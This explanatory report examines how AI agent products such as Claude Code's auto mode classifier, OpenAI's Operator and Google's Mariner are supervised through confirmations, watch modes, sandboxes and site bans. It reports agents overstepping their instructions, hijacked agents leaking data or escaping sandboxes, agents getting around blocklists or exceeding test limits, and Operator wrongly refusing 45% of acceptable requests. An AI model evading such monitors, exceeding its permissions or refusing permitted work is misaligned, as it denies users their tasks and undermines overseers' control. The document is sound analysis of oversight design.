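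Claude Code needs both network and file limits. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out the user's passwords, and without the file limit, it could tamper with the system and escape the sandbox. Anthropic says sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. It does not say how it measured this or whether its staff paid more attention to the remaining prompts.

A sandbox also can't distinguish useful actions from harmful ones within its limits, so a command that ruins the project's own files would run without a prompt. Anthropic warns in its documentation that sandboxing reduces the impact of a breach but doesn't eliminate the risk, and that Claude Code's built-in file tools run outside this sandbox.

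### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that users change how they supervise as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

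Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when needed. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) lend this some support in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The 17 experienced developers they interviewed also set limits in advance, planned jointly with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results.

The usage data can also be read less favourably. Users who have switched off the prompts can stop the agent only by interrupting it, so interruptions could rise even if users paid less attention. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, which does not necessarily prevent harm. The experience figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a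 day. These heavy users may have differed from other users from the start.

### Auto mode

On 24 March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a mode in which AI makes the permission decisions. Claude Code can read files and edit those in the project's folder without a check. Most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each one.

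The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, first gives a yes-or-no answer. If it flags the action, the classifier reasons about it at greater length and makes the final decision. Both stages receive the user's messages and the proposed actions but not Claude's explanations, so that those explanations can't sway the classifier toward approval.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches" (old working versions of the code). Claude tries to delete branches on the shared server, but the classifier blocks this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Claude then looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

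Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary actions from its employees' work, on 52 real cases where Claude overstepped its instructions, and on artificial attempts to leak data.

| Result | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 ordinary actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real oversteps missed (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempted data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

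The second stage removes about 95% of the needless blocks but more than doubles the number of dangerous actions missed. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Employees had refused some of the 52 actions, so people who read the prompts do catch some dangerous ones.

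In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that auto mode let through. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because an AI model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, so they may have used manual approval for riskier work.

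### A departure from human approval, or an answer to fatigue?

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans from 14 August 2026. This looks like a retreat from its August 2025 framework, which gave as an example Claude Code's rule of getting approval before it changes files. In auto mode, Claude Code can edit a project's files without approval from the user or the classifier. For dangerous commands, a model now decides whether the user has consented, and if it wrongly decides that they have, the user gets no prompt. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully, and still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

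Shavit and colleagues recommended requiring approval only for actions too important to get wrong, and suggested a ledger and automatic monitoring for the rest. Programmers can usually inspect and undo edits to a project with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of the files. The classifier is the kind of monitor the paper described, and Anthropic no longer charges most Claude Code subscribers for the extra computing it requires.

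The evidence supports auto mode as a replacement for prompts that users click through. It does not show that auto mode is safer than a few well-placed prompts about irreversible actions, because Anthropic compared it only with the existing stream of requests. Yan's results raise doubts about such prompts too, since participants approved nearly half of the unrequested actions even when a model had chosen which ones to show them. Claude Code in auto mode follows the 2023 paper's advice on automatic monitoring but only partly follows its advice on human approval.

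On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. Anthropic's published safety data on auto mode cover only Claude Code, where version control can often restore a damaged file. Users of the other apps may also have Claude send emails, which they can't take back.

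## When must the user watch or take control?

A confirmation prompt interrupts the user for one decision. Three other controls involve the user more directly. In takeover mode, the user operates the agent's browser, usually to type something the agent should not handle, such as a password. Watch mode pauses the agent on sensitive sites if the user stops watching. A stop or pause button lets the user halt the agent at any time.

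Only the stop button corresponds to one of the seven practices (interruptibility) in the 2023 OpenAI paper by Shavit and colleagues. They also suggested that an agent could periodically "time out" until a person reviewed its work and let it continue. They did not ask for anyone to watch the agent live, so OpenAI went beyond its own advice when it built watch mode into Operator.

### Signing in with Operator

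Suppose a user asks Operator to order groceries from an online supermarket. Operator opens the shop in its own remote browser and reaches the sign-in page. According to *Introducing Operator* (2025), OpenAI trained the model to ask the user to take over at this point. The user types the password into the remote browser, and Operator does not collect or take screenshots of what they enter. The user then returns control to Operator, which continues in the signed-in account.

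Operator makes the same request when a site requires payment details or shows a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated visitors. It also hands over control when it gets stuck, and the user can take over at any point.

This arrangement keeps the password from the model but lets it use the account. After the user hands back control, Operator's next screenshot shows whatever is on the page, which might include a home address or past orders. If the shop has a saved card, Operator can reach the end of the checkout without needing payment details, as it did with Fowler's eggs.

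The model has to recognise when to ask the user to take over, as it does with confirmation prompts. OpenAI published recall figures for Operator's confirmations and refusals, but none for takeovers.

### How watch mode works

OpenAI required the user to supervise Operator on email sites because a mistake there may do more harm. For example, Operator could share private information. If the user became inactive or left the page, Operator paused automatically, and the user could resume the task when they returned.

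OpenAI's example shows the warning for Gmail. It tells the user to monitor the site if they want the work to continue, says that the site handles sensitive data, and suggests enlarging the view of Operator's browser. The user can choose "Keep paused" or "Monitor task".

Watch mode has an advantage over a confirmation prompt because the user can notice a mistake that the model does not flag. If an agent opens the wrong person's message, a watching user has some warning before it sends anything. But software can detect a user's presence more easily than their attention. A person can keep the right page open without paying attention to it, and OpenAI does not explain how Operator decided that someone was inactive.

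The rule also covered only some sites. OpenAI gave email and financial services as examples. Shopping sites were apparently not covered, since Operator bought eggs for Fowler on Instacart after he had walked away from his computer.

From the start, users could run several Operator tasks at once. OpenAI's example was ordering a personalised mug on one site while booking a campsite on another. Watch mode would have limited this on sensitive sites, because it required the user to watch the page. With one task in a mailbox and another in a bank account, the user could watch only one, so the other would have to wait. OpenAI kept this requirement for high-risk sites such as email when it moved Operator to its o3 model in May 2025.

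### What OpenAI kept and dropped

ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, kept both the watch and takeover modes. At a login page, it paused and prompted the user to take control of its browser. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the product captured no screenshots while the user was in control. Afterwards, the agent tried to continue where it had stopped, but it sometimes had to re-establish the run or ask the user to take over again.

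OpenAI made watch mode last longer in ChatGPT agent. Once the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account, watch mode applied for the rest of the task. This makes sense because an agent that has read a private email can still reveal its contents on an ordinary website later.

OpenAI described watch mode only for the visual browser. ChatGPT agent could also read sources such as Google Drive through connectors, which link it to a service without opening the website. As documented, a user had to watch the agent read email on a web page but not through a connector. OpenAI reserved the right to revisit watch mode as it learned from use.

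ChatGPT agent could repeat a task daily, weekly or monthly, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that someone must be present. If the rule were applied literally, a weekly task that opened a mailbox at 6 a.m. while the user was asleep would pause until they woke up. The help page lists both features but doesn't explain how they worked together.

In October 2025, OpenAI released Atlas, a browser whose agent had fewer reasons to stop for a password. The agent worked in the user's own browser, so it could use sites where the user was already signed in. OpenAI offered a logged-out mode for users who did not want to give it that access. Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025) reports that OpenAI also demonstrated a "take control" button and a red "stop" button.

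OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the launch of agent mode, "You can watch it or you don't have to." But OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that the agent would pause to make sure the user was watching on "specific sensitive sites such as financial institutions". Neither that announcement nor OpenAI's June 2026 help page, *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, gives email as an example, although it had been OpenAI's main example for Operator.

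OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said watch mode would alert the user that a site was sensitive, require its tab to be active and pause the agent if the user moved away. Willison tried the code-hosting site GitHub and an online banking site, but neither seemed to trigger watch mode. As quoted in mbgsec's *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), Willison found that Atlas kept navigating after he had switched to another application.

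He tested only two sites, and OpenAI had promised the pause only on specific ones. Either his bank was not among them or the feature failed. Either way, users who rely on the agent to pause have no easy way of knowing where it will. The writer at mbgsec also warned that if an AI model decides when to start watch mode, an attack that hijacks the agent might affect that decision too. A fixed list of sites would avoid this weakness, but only for the sites on it.

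OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026, as it announced in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, and by September ChatGPT agent was also unavailable. OpenAI now directs users to ChatGPT Work, which uses a "cloud browser" on a remote computer. The cloud browser could not sign in to websites at first, but Notebookcheck reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had changed it to allow this.

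Signing in no longer requires a takeover. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a secure form where the user enters a username and password. Before the form appears, a second AI model checks the request for signs of phishing, and the user can inspect the web address and a preview. The credentials go directly to the remote browser, and OpenAI says the model cannot see them. This is more protective than Operator's method while the user is typing. But the session stays signed in for later tasks until it expires, so the user may be absent the next time the agent enters the account.

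Takeover is now mainly a way to help a stuck agent. The user can ask for a link to the cloud browser and operate it from a phone or computer.

The help page doesn't mention watch mode. A task can continue after the user closes the computer or turns off the phone, and it pauses only when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. OpenAI suggests using the agent to reconcile invoices and update records in accounting software, the kind of work Operator might have required the user to watch. By default, ChatGPT asks before it visits a new website, which lets the user control where the agent goes but doesn't show what it does there.

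| | Operator, January 2025 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Atlas, October 2025 | Cloud browser, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing in | User takes over | User takes over | Agent can use existing logins | User fills in a secure form |
| User leaves a sensitive site | Agent pauses | Agent pauses, for the rest of the task | Agent should pause on certain sites | No pause documented |
| Taking over at will | At any point | At any point | "Take control" button | Through a link, on request |

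### From one tab to ten machines

Google changed its approach more openly. When it announced Project Mariner in December 2024, the agent could type, scroll and click only in the browser's active tab. Google presented this limit as a way to keep users aware of what the agent was doing. It was also inconvenient, because users could not work in another tab while the agent was running.

In May 2025, Google moved Mariner's work to virtual machines (simulated computers) on its servers. According to Google's *How to use Project Mariner*, a user can run up to ten tasks at once, if capacity permits. For each task, the user can open a live view of the site, screen captures and a written list of steps, and can use buttons to take over, pause, resume or cancel. If Mariner needs an answer, it pauses the task, places it under "Needs attention" and resumes once the user replies.

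The user can also replay a task while it is running or afterwards. Replays show a blank screen for the periods when the user had taken over, which protects passwords if the user shares the recording. Sharing still carries a risk, because anyone with the link can open the task, and if the task is unfinished, the link automatically includes later updates.

When Mariner runs ten tasks on ten machines, its user can give each task only a tenth of the attention, and Mariner is no better at supervising itself than it is on one machine. A user who checks the ten tasks in turn, for 30 seconds each, leaves each one unwatched for four and a half minutes at a time. If the agent acts every five seconds, it takes 54 actions on a task between checks, nearly enough to complete the sixty-action grocery order.

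Google's tools partly make up for this. With a replay, a user can check twenty minutes of work in two, and the "Needs attention" list shows which tasks are waiting. Users can also supervise in advance by recording themselves doing a task and editing the steps Mariner learns from the recording before they launch it. But a replay reveals a wrong purchase only after the agent has made it, and a task that is going wrong does not appear on the list if Mariner has not detected the problem.

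Google's advice to users is hard to reconcile with Mariner running ten tasks at once. Google asks them to "maintain close supervision" where appropriate, for instance when Mariner is logged in to sensitive sites, and to be ready to press pause or cancel. It also warns that the built-in protections do not replace active oversight and may not always work. After May 2025, users had to go and look at the agent's work, which the December 2024 design had put in front of them.

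In March 2026, the help page still described Mariner as an early research prototype for American subscribers, and the ten-task limit had not changed.

### Agents in the user's own browser and computer

Gemini in Chrome works in an ordinary browser tab, which it marks with an icon. The user can switch to another tab, and a notification appears at the top of the browser when the task needs attention. At any time, the user can open the agent's tab, click "Take over task", do a step by hand and click "Give back task". Gemini also hands certain steps, such as payments, to the user, but the user usually doesn't need to take over for a sign-in through Google Password Manager.

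The user can end the task by clicking "Stop" or closing the tab. Closing the tab is probably the easiest stop control to remember, because people already do this when something goes wrong on a website.

Google calls monitoring the most important protection when using this feature. It also allows AI Pro subscribers 20 multi-step requests a day and AI Ultra subscribers 200. If each request took ten minutes, watching all 200 would take more than 33 hours, so Google cannot expect its heaviest users to monitor every task. It asks for extra care only with important work, sensitive sites and connected apps.

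Copilot Actions in Windows, which Microsoft began previewing in late 2025, runs in an "agent workspace", a separate Windows desktop, while the user keeps using their own desktop. The agent works with the files and programs on the user's computer, so a takeover mode for one browser would not be enough. It has its own Windows account, with fewer rights than the user's, and can initially access a limited set of personal folders, such as Documents and Downloads.

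The feature was off by default, and an administrator had to turn it on. Users could follow the agent's progress and take control, but Microsoft did not require them to watch. Instead, the agent's separate account limits what it can reach when unwatched and lets Windows distinguish its actions from the user's. The account does less to protect the folders the agent is allowed to use, since an agent with permission to change files in Documents can still overwrite the wrong one.

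### Stopping halfway through

All these products give the user some way to stop the agent. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* says that users can interrupt, take over or stop a task at any point. Mariner has a cancel button, and Gemini in Chrome stops when the user closes its tab. OpenAI therefore followed the simplest part of its own advice on interruptibility, and Google provided the same safeguard.

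Besides an off switch, Shavit and colleagues wanted users to be able to halt one kind of action, for instance by withdrawing the agent's access to financial credentials. The products offer similar controls, but over websites rather than kinds of action. Operator's users could log out of every website with one click. Users of Gemini in Chrome can withdraw its permission to sign in to a particular site, and users of the cloud browser can block a site. A shopper who wants the agent to keep comparing prices at a shop but stop making payments there would have to instruct it to do so, and the model might misunderstand.

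The paper's recommendation for half-finished work is harder to carry out. In its example, a user shuts down an agent that is arranging a five-person meeting and has sent two of the invitations. Those two people now expect a meeting that may never happen. Shavit and colleagues suggest that, before it starts, the agent launch a script that will notify anyone already invited if the agent stops.

Such a script would have to run separately from the agent so that it could still send apologies if the agent crashed. It would also need an up-to-date list of recipients, with one person after the first invitation, two after the second, and nobody once all five have gone out. Choosing a response is harder for travel than for a meeting. If an agent stops after booking a flight but before booking the hotel, the best response might be to cancel the flight, find a hotel or wait for the user. Shavit and colleagues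 recognised that choosing among such options could itself require an agent.

None of OpenAI's documents on Operator, ChatGPT agent, Atlas or the cloud browser describes a fallback of this kind, and neither do Google's help pages for Mariner and Gemini in Chrome. Microsoft does not appear to have documented one for the Windows workspace. The nearest equivalents help the user or the agent resume the work, but leave the repair to the user. ChatGPT agent tried to continue from where it had left off before a takeover. With Mariner, the user could read the list of steps, see that two invitations had gone out and write to the guests personally.

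Watch mode can itself leave a task half finished. Suppose Operator is sending five invitations from a webmail account and its user walks away after the second. Operator correctly pauses, but if the user forgets to come back, two guests keep the afternoon free and the other three are never invited. Pausing is still better than letting the agent send messages unobserved, but it is harmless only if the rest of the work can wait.

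Shavit and colleagues left open how to build fallbacks for the wide range of tasks an agent might perform, and asked whether users should approve an action only if it comes with one. OpenAI therefore broke no promise by omitting fallbacks, but it had identified the problem well before Operator's launch, using a calendar example similar to the errands it later marketed Operator for.

Under the same practice, stopping an agent should also stop its sub-agents, which are other agents it has started. Mariner's ten tasks don't test this well, because the user starts each one, and the help page describes a cancel button for each task rather than one for all ten. The help pages for the other browser agents don't describe how stopping a task affects any sub-agents either. Users managed the schedule for ChatGPT agent's repeating tasks on a separate page, so someone who stopped one run also had to remember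 to cancel future runs.

### Should agents work while nobody watches?

The main argument for letting agents work in the background is that an agent saves little time if someone has to watch it. Futurism pointed out that OpenAI's advice to monitor Atlas meant watching it take 10 minutes to put three items in an Amazon basket, or 16 minutes to find flights. Most people could fill the basket faster themselves. OpenAI now promotes ChatGPT Work as a way to start a task from a phone and check on it between meetings.

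Watching also does not reliably catch errors, since people in the supervision studies missed some even with the agent's browser in front of them. Background work can be more secure because the cloud browser cannot use the saved passwords, cookies or open tabs in the user's personal browser, whereas an agent in Atlas could act in accounts where its user was already signed in.

The argument against letting agents work in the background is that an absent user cannot catch what the agent fails to flag. When one of OpenAI's agents skipped a confirmation, a user watching the screen still had a chance to catch the action, which a user who had turned off the phone would not. Background work also delays the discovery of errors. A credit card app may report an unwanted purchase within minutes, but there is no similar alert when an agent emails the wrong colleague.

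Companies can also tell users to monitor an agent instead of protecting them better. When Atlas launched, Willison complained that its main defence against hidden instructions seemed to be "expecting the user to carefully watch what agent mode is doing at all times". A company that designs an agent to work while users do other things, but tells them to watch it closely, benefits commercially from the background work and leaves users to take the blame if something goes wrong.

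The disagreement is largely about how reliably the agent stops by itself. If it always paused before a consequential action and showed the user enough to judge that action, watching the other steps would add very little. OpenAI's perfect test scores on payments make this plausible for purchases, at least on the sites and tasks it tested. The case for letting the agent work in the background is already strong for reading, comparing and filling a basket, because the user can inspect the result and discard it.

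Email is the harder case because a replay or a better log cannot undo a mistake, and the model has to recognise risk from the content of a message as well as from the button it is about to press. OpenAI evidently agreed in January 2025, when Operator would continue in a mailbox only while the user stayed on the page.

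## Which tasks were the agents kept from doing?

OpenAI did not let Operator buy or sell shares, even if the user was watching and ready to approve the trade. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues had recommended banning agents from some actions outright, because a ban sets a known limit on what an agent will do. Their example was controlling weapons, and they did not list any everyday tasks.

### Where a company can put a ban

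A company that does not want its agent to gamble can train the model to refuse requests to place bets. The model must then recognise those requests, and it will sometimes fail, perhaps when a request only mentions "putting £20 on Saturday's match".

The company can also build the ban into the product by giving the agent's browser a list of gambling sites that it will not open. As with Chrome's list of sensitive sites, the block holds even if a user or web page persuades the agent to try a listed site. But the list may omit new betting sites, and the agent can't close a user's account at a listed site.

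Finally, the company can forbid gambling in its usage policy, the rules that users accept. This gives the company grounds to suspend users who bet anyway, but it can't stop the bets themselves.

OpenAI used all three methods for Operator. According to *Computer-Using Agent*, OpenAI's research post accompanying the launch, the company blocked Operator from many gambling sites, adult entertainment sites, and drug and gun retailers. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse many harmful tasks and illegal or regulated activities. Its usage guidelines for Operator prohibited uses including impersonating people without their consent and automating decisions in "high consequence domains" such as stock trading. Automated checkers reviewed conversations in real time and could issue a warning or a block, and OpenAI could revoke access after repeated violations.

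### What Operator refused

Some of Operator's refusals protected other people from the user. In an example from OpenAI, someone asks Operator to order two chemicals to a home address "for personal research purposes", and it declines because the purchase involves regulated substances. OpenAI tested Operator on harmful tasks of this kind, including requests that turned harmful mid-conversation, and Operator refused 97% of them.

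OpenAI also had Operator decline some lawful tasks because a mistake would do too much harm. These proactive refusals covered stock trades, banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, such as those on job applications.

A confirmation prompt would have been a weak safeguard for some of these tasks. A user who approves a share sale with a misplaced digit can buy the shares back, but the price may have risen by then. In the hiring example, a bad decision harms the applicant, who never sees the prompt. OpenAI did not explain its choices task by task, but both examples fit the way it graded tasks by harm and reversibility.

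OpenAI's restrictions on Operator depended on the kind of task, not the amount of money. Under the rules OpenAI described, Operator would refuse to move $20 between a user's own accounts but would buy a $2,000 laptop once the user confirmed the order. This makes some sense because shops often accept returned laptops, and a model can recognise a bank transfer more easily than it can judge whether a sum is large for a particular user.

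OpenAI measured the proactive refusals on artificially generated tasks rather than real requests. Recall was 94%, so Operator failed to refuse about 6% of the tasks it should have refused. OpenAI does not report how many tasks it tested or how many harmless errands Operator refused because they resembled banking.

When Operator failed to refuse a forbidden task, it could still ask the user for confirmation. It asked in 92% of the cases that called for confirmation. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, Operator would neither refuse nor ask in about one forbidden task in 200 (0.06 × 0.08 = 0.0048). But the failures may well be related, because a model that misinterprets what a button on a bank's website does is likely to fail at both. Watch mode on financial sites gave the user another chance to step in.

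Judging by these results, OpenAI followed the 2023 advice with its list of blocked sites and partly followed it with its trained refusals, which worked most of the time.

### The cost of caution

OpenAI tuned Operator to be especially cautious for its first release, and acknowledged that it refused acceptable requests far more often than GPT-4o. A model makes this mistake when, for example, it treats a question about how to "kill" a frozen program as a threat. On OpenAI's standard test, developed for ChatGPT, Operator wrongly refused 45% of acceptable requests, compared with 10% for GPT-4o.

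Operator's extra refusals had some benefit on a harder set of forbidden requests, where it avoided unsafe answers 92% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. Both models scored 100% on the standard set, so OpenAI could measure no benefit from the extra refusals there.

The 55% comes from a test that OpenAI designed for conversations with ChatGPT, and most people who order groceries ask for nothing close to a forbidden topic. It therefore does not mean that Operator refused nearly half of its users' errands. Over-refusal is a bigger problem for users whose lawful errands resemble unlawful ones, such as ordering cold medicine from a pharmacy.

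When OpenAI moved Operator to its o3 model in May 2025, the agent continued to refuse banking transactions and high-stakes decisions. On a test of agentic tasks, over-refusals (refusals of harmless requests) fell from 30% to 13%, while refusals of illegal activities and of prohibited financial activities both rose from 97% to 100%. The old model's over-refusal rate had been 45% in January, so OpenAI apparently used a different test in May.

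None of these figures measures what users lost when OpenAI barred Operator from banking tasks. A user could not have Operator pay a bill from a bank's website, and OpenAI's test would have counted that refusal as a success.

### Anthropic's limits

When Anthropic released computer use in October 2024, customers supplied the computer and the browser, so Anthropic had no browser of its own in which to block websites. Customers could restrict the agent to a list of approved sites, and Anthropic could still train the model, screen customers' requests and set terms of use.

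The launch came two weeks before the US elections, and Anthropic was on alert for misuse that might undermine trust in them. It monitored requests for election-related activity and had systems for "nudging" Claude away from creating and posting social media content, registering web domains and using government websites. Its documentation also described limits on creating social media accounts. Someone running a network of fake campaign pages would need to do several of these things.

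Anthropic nudged Claude away from these tasks rather than banning them. It did not explain whether Claude would refuse such a task, suggest another way of doing it or comply if the user insisted, and it published no success rate for the nudges. The nudges could also interfere with ordinary errands, such as renewing a driving licence on a government site. These limits went beyond anything Anthropic had recommended by then.

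By August 2025, when the Claude for Chrome pilot began, Anthropic controlled the browser extension and could block sites directly. When it announced the pilot, it said the blocked categories included financial services, adult content and pirated content.

OpenAI and Anthropic treated bank websites differently. Operator could look up the date of last month's rent payment while the user watched, and its model was trained to refuse only if asked to move money. Claude for Chrome could not open the site. Anthropic's approach blocked more useful tasks, but it did not rely on the model to distinguish a lookup from a transfer, or on the user to pay attention.

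### Could Project Mariner buy anything?

Reports differ on whether Project Mariner, Google's December 2024 prototype, could complete a purchase. MediaPost's *Google Tests Project Mariner, An AI Agent That Can Make Purchases* reported that Mariner could fill a shopping basket and asked for final confirmation before buying. 9to5Google quoted Google saying much the same. But TechCrunch reported that Mariner could not check out or accept cookies or terms of service.

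According to Data Phoenix's *Google's Project Mariner is an agent that browses the web*, Mariner needed the user's confirmation to fill in credit card details or buy something, and it could not accept cookies or terms of service on the user's behalf.

In all these accounts, Mariner would not buy anything without the user, but they differ on who completed the order. Google's own statement is the best evidence of the rule it intended, which was that the user had to confirm a purchase. TechCrunch may have described how the prototype behaved, perhaps stopping at the basket and leaving the user to pay. A complete ban on checkout is therefore unconfirmed. The ban on accepting cookies and terms is more plausible, since Google's quoted statement doesn't contradict it.

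By March 2026, Google had set out clearer rules for Mariner. It wrote that Mariner aimed to ask for confirmation before accepting terms of service or finalising a financial transaction, and that it might hand control to the user for passwords and payment details. If the 2024 reports were right, Google had replaced a ban on accepting terms with a confirmation requirement.

Google made a similar choice about cookies in a related product. In October 2025, *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* disclosed that versions of this model had been powering Mariner. Google's developer documentation, *Computer use*, gives clicking an "accept cookie banner" as an example of an action that may need the user's confirmation. An agent that can't dismiss such a banner may be unable to use the site, so banning the click would prevent many harmless tasks.

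Android Authority (2026) reported in May that Google was shutting Mariner down and moving many of its features into other Gemini products.

### Which bans lasted?

OpenAI kept Operator's ban on bank transfers when it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Enterprise AI World's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT agent Bringing Agentic Capabilities to the Masses* reports that OpenAI trained the agent to refuse such transfers and required confirmation for purchases. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks* also reports that OpenAI blocked the transfers.

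OpenAI described different limits for Atlas in October 2025. The agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or reach other programs on the computer. OpenAI had earlier emphasised refusal as the safeguard for financial sites, but its launch announcement for Atlas promised supervision through watch mode. This does not prove that Atlas would make a bank transfer. OpenAI later promoted its cloud browser for accounting work.

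For Gemini in Chrome, Google relies heavily on having the user take over for steps such as making payments and creating accounts. Google also suggests using the agent for "online finance chores like fetching receipts". Anthropic blocked Claude from bank websites during its 2025 pilot, so Claude could not have fetched receipts from them.

A handover lets the agent do most of an errand and leaves the last step to the user. It also has an advantage over a confirmation prompt, because the user sees the shop's own checkout page. In the egg purchase, a handover would have let Fowler check the fees himself, whereas a prompt might have repeated Operator's mistaken total.

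Google still has some outright limits. Gemini in Chrome has safeguards meant to recognise and decline harmful requests, including those that may violate Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. Chrome also restricts the agent to websites and actions relevant to the current task. An agent booking a restaurant, for example, should have no reason to open the user's medical records.

| Product | Tasks or sites ruled out | Safeguard at a bank's website |
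|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | Stock trades, banking transactions, high-stakes decisions; many gambling sites, adult sites, drug and gun retailers | User must watch; model refuses transactions |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High-risk tasks such as bank transfers | User must watch; model refuses transfers |
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | Sites for financial services, adult content and pirated content | Site blocked |
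| Atlas, October 2025 | Running code, downloading files, installing extensions | Agent should pause unless the user watches |
| Gemini in Chrome, 2026 | Harmful requests; sites and actions unrelated to the task | Agent aims to ask first and may hand over a payment |

The companies also tightened some rules. Anthropic replaced Claude's confirmation prompt for purchases with a ban, although it later relaxed its ban on permanent deletions. Between April and July 2026, Google began telling users to review Gemini's plan and click "Start Task" before the work began.

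Sometimes a company only advises against a risky use. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* tells users not to schedule sensitive or critical tasks, because they may be unable to stop a mistake if the task runs while they are offline. The agent may still ask for confirmation during some browser tasks, but Google largely relies on users to follow this advice. An agent trained to refuse to schedule such tasks would also protect users who don't read the help page.

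The companies published few reasons for changing particular rules. OpenAI had described its refusals of banking and high-stakes decisions as a choice for "this early stage", and Anthropic had promised to keep adjusting its limits to balance usefulness with responsible use, so relaxing these bans later would not break a promise. But neither company said how reliable an agent would have to become before it could do tasks such as transferring money. Without such a threshold, outsiders can't tell whether a company lifted a ban because the agent improved or because customers wanted the feature.

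### Could an agent get around a ban?

Shavit and colleagues warned that hard-coded restrictions may become less effective as agents grow more capable, especially if developers have not trained the agents to respect them. Such an agent might email a person to get a forbidden action done, and might also hide the consequences from its user.

A site list can also fail simply because it is incomplete. Suppose a user asks an agent to place a bet and the browser refuses to open a well-known bookmaker. A weak agent gives up, while a more capable one searches until it finds a bookmaker that isn't on the list. It need not intend to deceive anyone, because it may treat the blocked page as an ordinary obstacle. An agent trained to understand that the company has forbidden gambling would be more likely to stop.

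In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which agents exceeded the intended limits of cybersecurity tests. These incidents did not involve product launches.

Shavit and colleagues suggested that deployers use strong network controls, so that an agent can reach the outside world only through monitored channels. They also suggested sandboxes, but doubted that current ones could contain highly capable agents. Both measures are harder to apply to a consumer agent than to one that works on a fixed set of files. An agent that books restaurants and answers email must be able to visit unfamiliar websites and write to strangers, and it could use either ability to get around a ban.

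## Who applies the safeguards when customers build the agent?

OpenAI could block gambling sites in Operator because it ran the browser as well as the model. A supermarket that wants its own shopping agent can pay to use a model through an API, which lets one company's program use another's service. The supermarket then writes the program that carries out the model's clicks and chooses which computer it runs on, which websites it can reach and whether shoppers see a prompt before the agent pays.

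In Shavit and colleagues' terms, the supermarket is now the system deployer. The model keeps any caution it learned in training, but a confirmation screen, a site list or a stop button exists only if the supermarket builds one. Microsoft's Copilot Studio is a halfway arrangement. A business sets up an agent by filling in settings instead of writing code, so the defaults matter as much as the settings it changes.

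### Anthropic's precautions and its loop

Anthropic sold computer use to software developers from October 2024. In its launch documentation, Anthropic's *Computer use (beta)*, it suggested that they consider precautions such as these:

- running the agent on a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges
- keeping sensitive data, such as login details, away from the model
- limiting internet access to a list of approved domains
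- asking a human to confirm decisions with real-world consequences, and anything that needs consent, such as accepting cookies, paying or agreeing to terms of service

Anthropic also asked developers to warn their users of the risks, get those users' consent, and review Claude's actions and logs. The confirmation steps it recommended were much like the prompts that OpenAI built into Operator three months later, but Anthropic's customers had to build them themselves.

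The same page describes how the agent works. For the supermarket, the steps would be:

1. The supermarket's program sends Claude the shopper's request and a list of tools, such as one for controlling the screen, mouse and keyboard.
2. Claude replies with a request for an action, for example a click at a certain point.
3. The program carries out the action on the virtual machine and returns the result, such as a new screenshot.
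4. Claude either requests another action, which sends the program back to step 3, or writes a text answer, which ends the task.

Anthropic uses the term "agent loop" for the repetition of steps 3 and 4 "without user input". This is consistent with the advice on confirmation, because a developer can add a confirmation step to the loop. But a developer who builds exactly these four steps gets a program without one.

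The question belongs at the start of step 3, after the program receives the action and before it carries it out. Claude can't click anything itself, so if the program blocks the action, nothing happens on the screen.

It is hard to know when to ask the shopper, because the program receives something like "left click at 512, 742", which doesn't show whether the button under the pointer says "Next page" or "Place order". Asking before every action would mean up to sixty prompts for one grocery order. The developer could have a second model examine the screenshot before each click, at extra cost. The cheapest method is to instruct Claude to stop and ask in words before it pays. A text reply contains no action, so the loop ends and the shopper can answer. This method depends on the model's judgement, as Operator's prompts did when Operator bought Fowler's eggs.

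### Did the reference implementation ask?

Anthropic supplied a reference implementation, a working example for developers to copy or adapt, and recommended trying it before reading the rest of the documentation. The implementation included a container, the tools, the agent loop and a web page for watching the agent. Willison started it with a single command, and it completed his first request, which was to visit his website and search for pelicans.

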